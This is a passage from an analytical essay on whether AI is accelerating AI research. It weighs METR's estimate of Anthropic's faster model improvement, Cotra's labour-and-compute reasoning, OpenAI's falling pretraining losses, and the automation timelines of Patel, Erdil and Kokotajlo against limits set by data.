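A more basic objection is that AI labour could make the same data more useful. If it finds a learning method that gets ten times as much from each example, D is in effect 10, and Y rises to about 18. This is Davidson's case for sample efficiency in economic terms.

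This works for a shortage of quantity but not for a complete lack of coverage. When ρ is negative and D is zero, Y is also zero, and multiplying by ten still gives zero. In practice D is rarely zero, since a model trained without data from a particular factory may have learned something useful from videos of other workplaces.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Its staff concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff wouldn't be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

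The main public evidence that AI progress has accelerated is an index that merges many benchmarks into one scale. Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it.

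Outsiders can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The public therefore can't tell what METR learned about data.

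Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if overall progress doubled, AI must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Training compute didn't grow any faster, so all of the acceleration had to come from software. If half of all progress used to come from software, software now has to improve (2 − 0.5)/0.5 = 3 times as fast. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

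Labour is only one input to software progress, because researchers also need compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and compute matter equally and that ρ is near 0. Labour then has to rise with the square of the speed-up, so making software improve two to three times as fast requires four to nine times the labour. Faster progress also uses up easy improvements sooner, so Cotra's final guess is that labour has to rise about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report an increase of about twelvefold.

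With ρ at −1, extra labour could at most double the pace of software progress, which is less than METR's main estimate requires. If that estimate is right, labour must be able to substitute for experiments fairly well. But if overall progress is only 1.4 times as fast, software needs to improve 1.8 times as fast, which is possible even with ρ at −1. Neither case isolates the effect of data, because Cotra's calculation counts data as part of software. If Anthropic bought or generated far more data than the year before, that would also look like faster software progress.

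OpenAI's pretraining losses also seem to have started falling faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses the losses of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A shortage of text evidently didn't stop these models from getting better at predicting code.

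gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, gives a less dramatic reading. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once. In that case some of the fast period is catching up, and its slope is a poor guide to 2027.

### Why Patel and Erdil expect different dates

Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, he predicted in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

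AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a large part of the reason. Patel accepts that AI is better at solving stated problems than at asking new questions, but argues that this matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand concepts, whereas AI companies mostly want a training method that gives better results, which they can measure. Trying many ideas and keeping what works would therefore be far more useful to AI companies than to mathematicians.

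In a comment quoted in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), the AI researcher Cindy Wu objects that someone first has to define what counts as better, and that most of the work is building the data and environments behind a good metric. Patel replies that general progress already has good metrics, such as loss on unseen text or how fast a model masters a new video game. He adds that data have improved mainly through filtering and synthetic text, which require no expertise outside machine learning.

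That reply relies on the experiment with Han, which covered only public text for pretraining. AI companies pay lawyers and bankers for data used in later stages of training, so the experiment can't show how much progress depends on that data.

Ege Erdil, who helped refit the Chinchilla law and now works at Google DeepMind, hasn't moved as far. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance of an explosion over the next three years with compute fixed and non-synthetic data roughly fixed. Erdil's median date for full automation is still 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, puts the chance of an explosion above 50 per cent and expects AI's need for so many examples to disappear fairly quickly once progress accelerates.

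Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree less than the dates 2030 and 2040 suggest, because the dates refer to different events. AI could match every expert years before it does all the work, since full automation probably also requires robots and companies willing to use them. But they do disagree about whether AI can keep improving using the data people have already supplied, and METR's public evidence doesn't resolve that.

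### From checkable tasks to real-world data

An index made mostly of checkable tasks can start rising twice as fast even if other abilities improve no faster. Suppose checkable tasks have 80 per cent of the weight. If progress on them becomes 2.25 times as fast and progress on the rest doesn't change, the index rises 0.8 × 2.25 + 0.2 × 1 = 2 times as fast. These weights are invented, but much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

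Epoch AI's forecast for 2030 shows how progress can differ between the two kinds of task. It expected AI to help mathematicians formalise proof sketches by 2030, but by October 2026 AI was already proving major open conjectures. Epoch AI noted that models can train on realistic mathematics and software tasks entirely on computers. In medicine, it expected that few if any drugs approved by 2030 would have benefited from the AI tools of the time. The mathematics results are no reason to think that prediction is too cautious, since a drug still has to go through years of trials.

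Faster progress on checkable tasks could still help indirectly, if AI research produces a model that needs few real examples to learn. Patel's test of how fast a model masters an unfamiliar video game would detect such a model early, without any data from factories or hospitals. The test wouldn't show whether the model could learn physical work as quickly.

For 2027, Erdil predicts AI that can beat any game on the online store Steam, and AI that can control robots to do simple physical jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. If the game-playing AI arrives well before the robot-controlling AI, progress on computers is running ahead of progress that needs the physical world. If both arrive on time, it will matter how many hours of robot data the AI needed to learn jobs like folding laundry.
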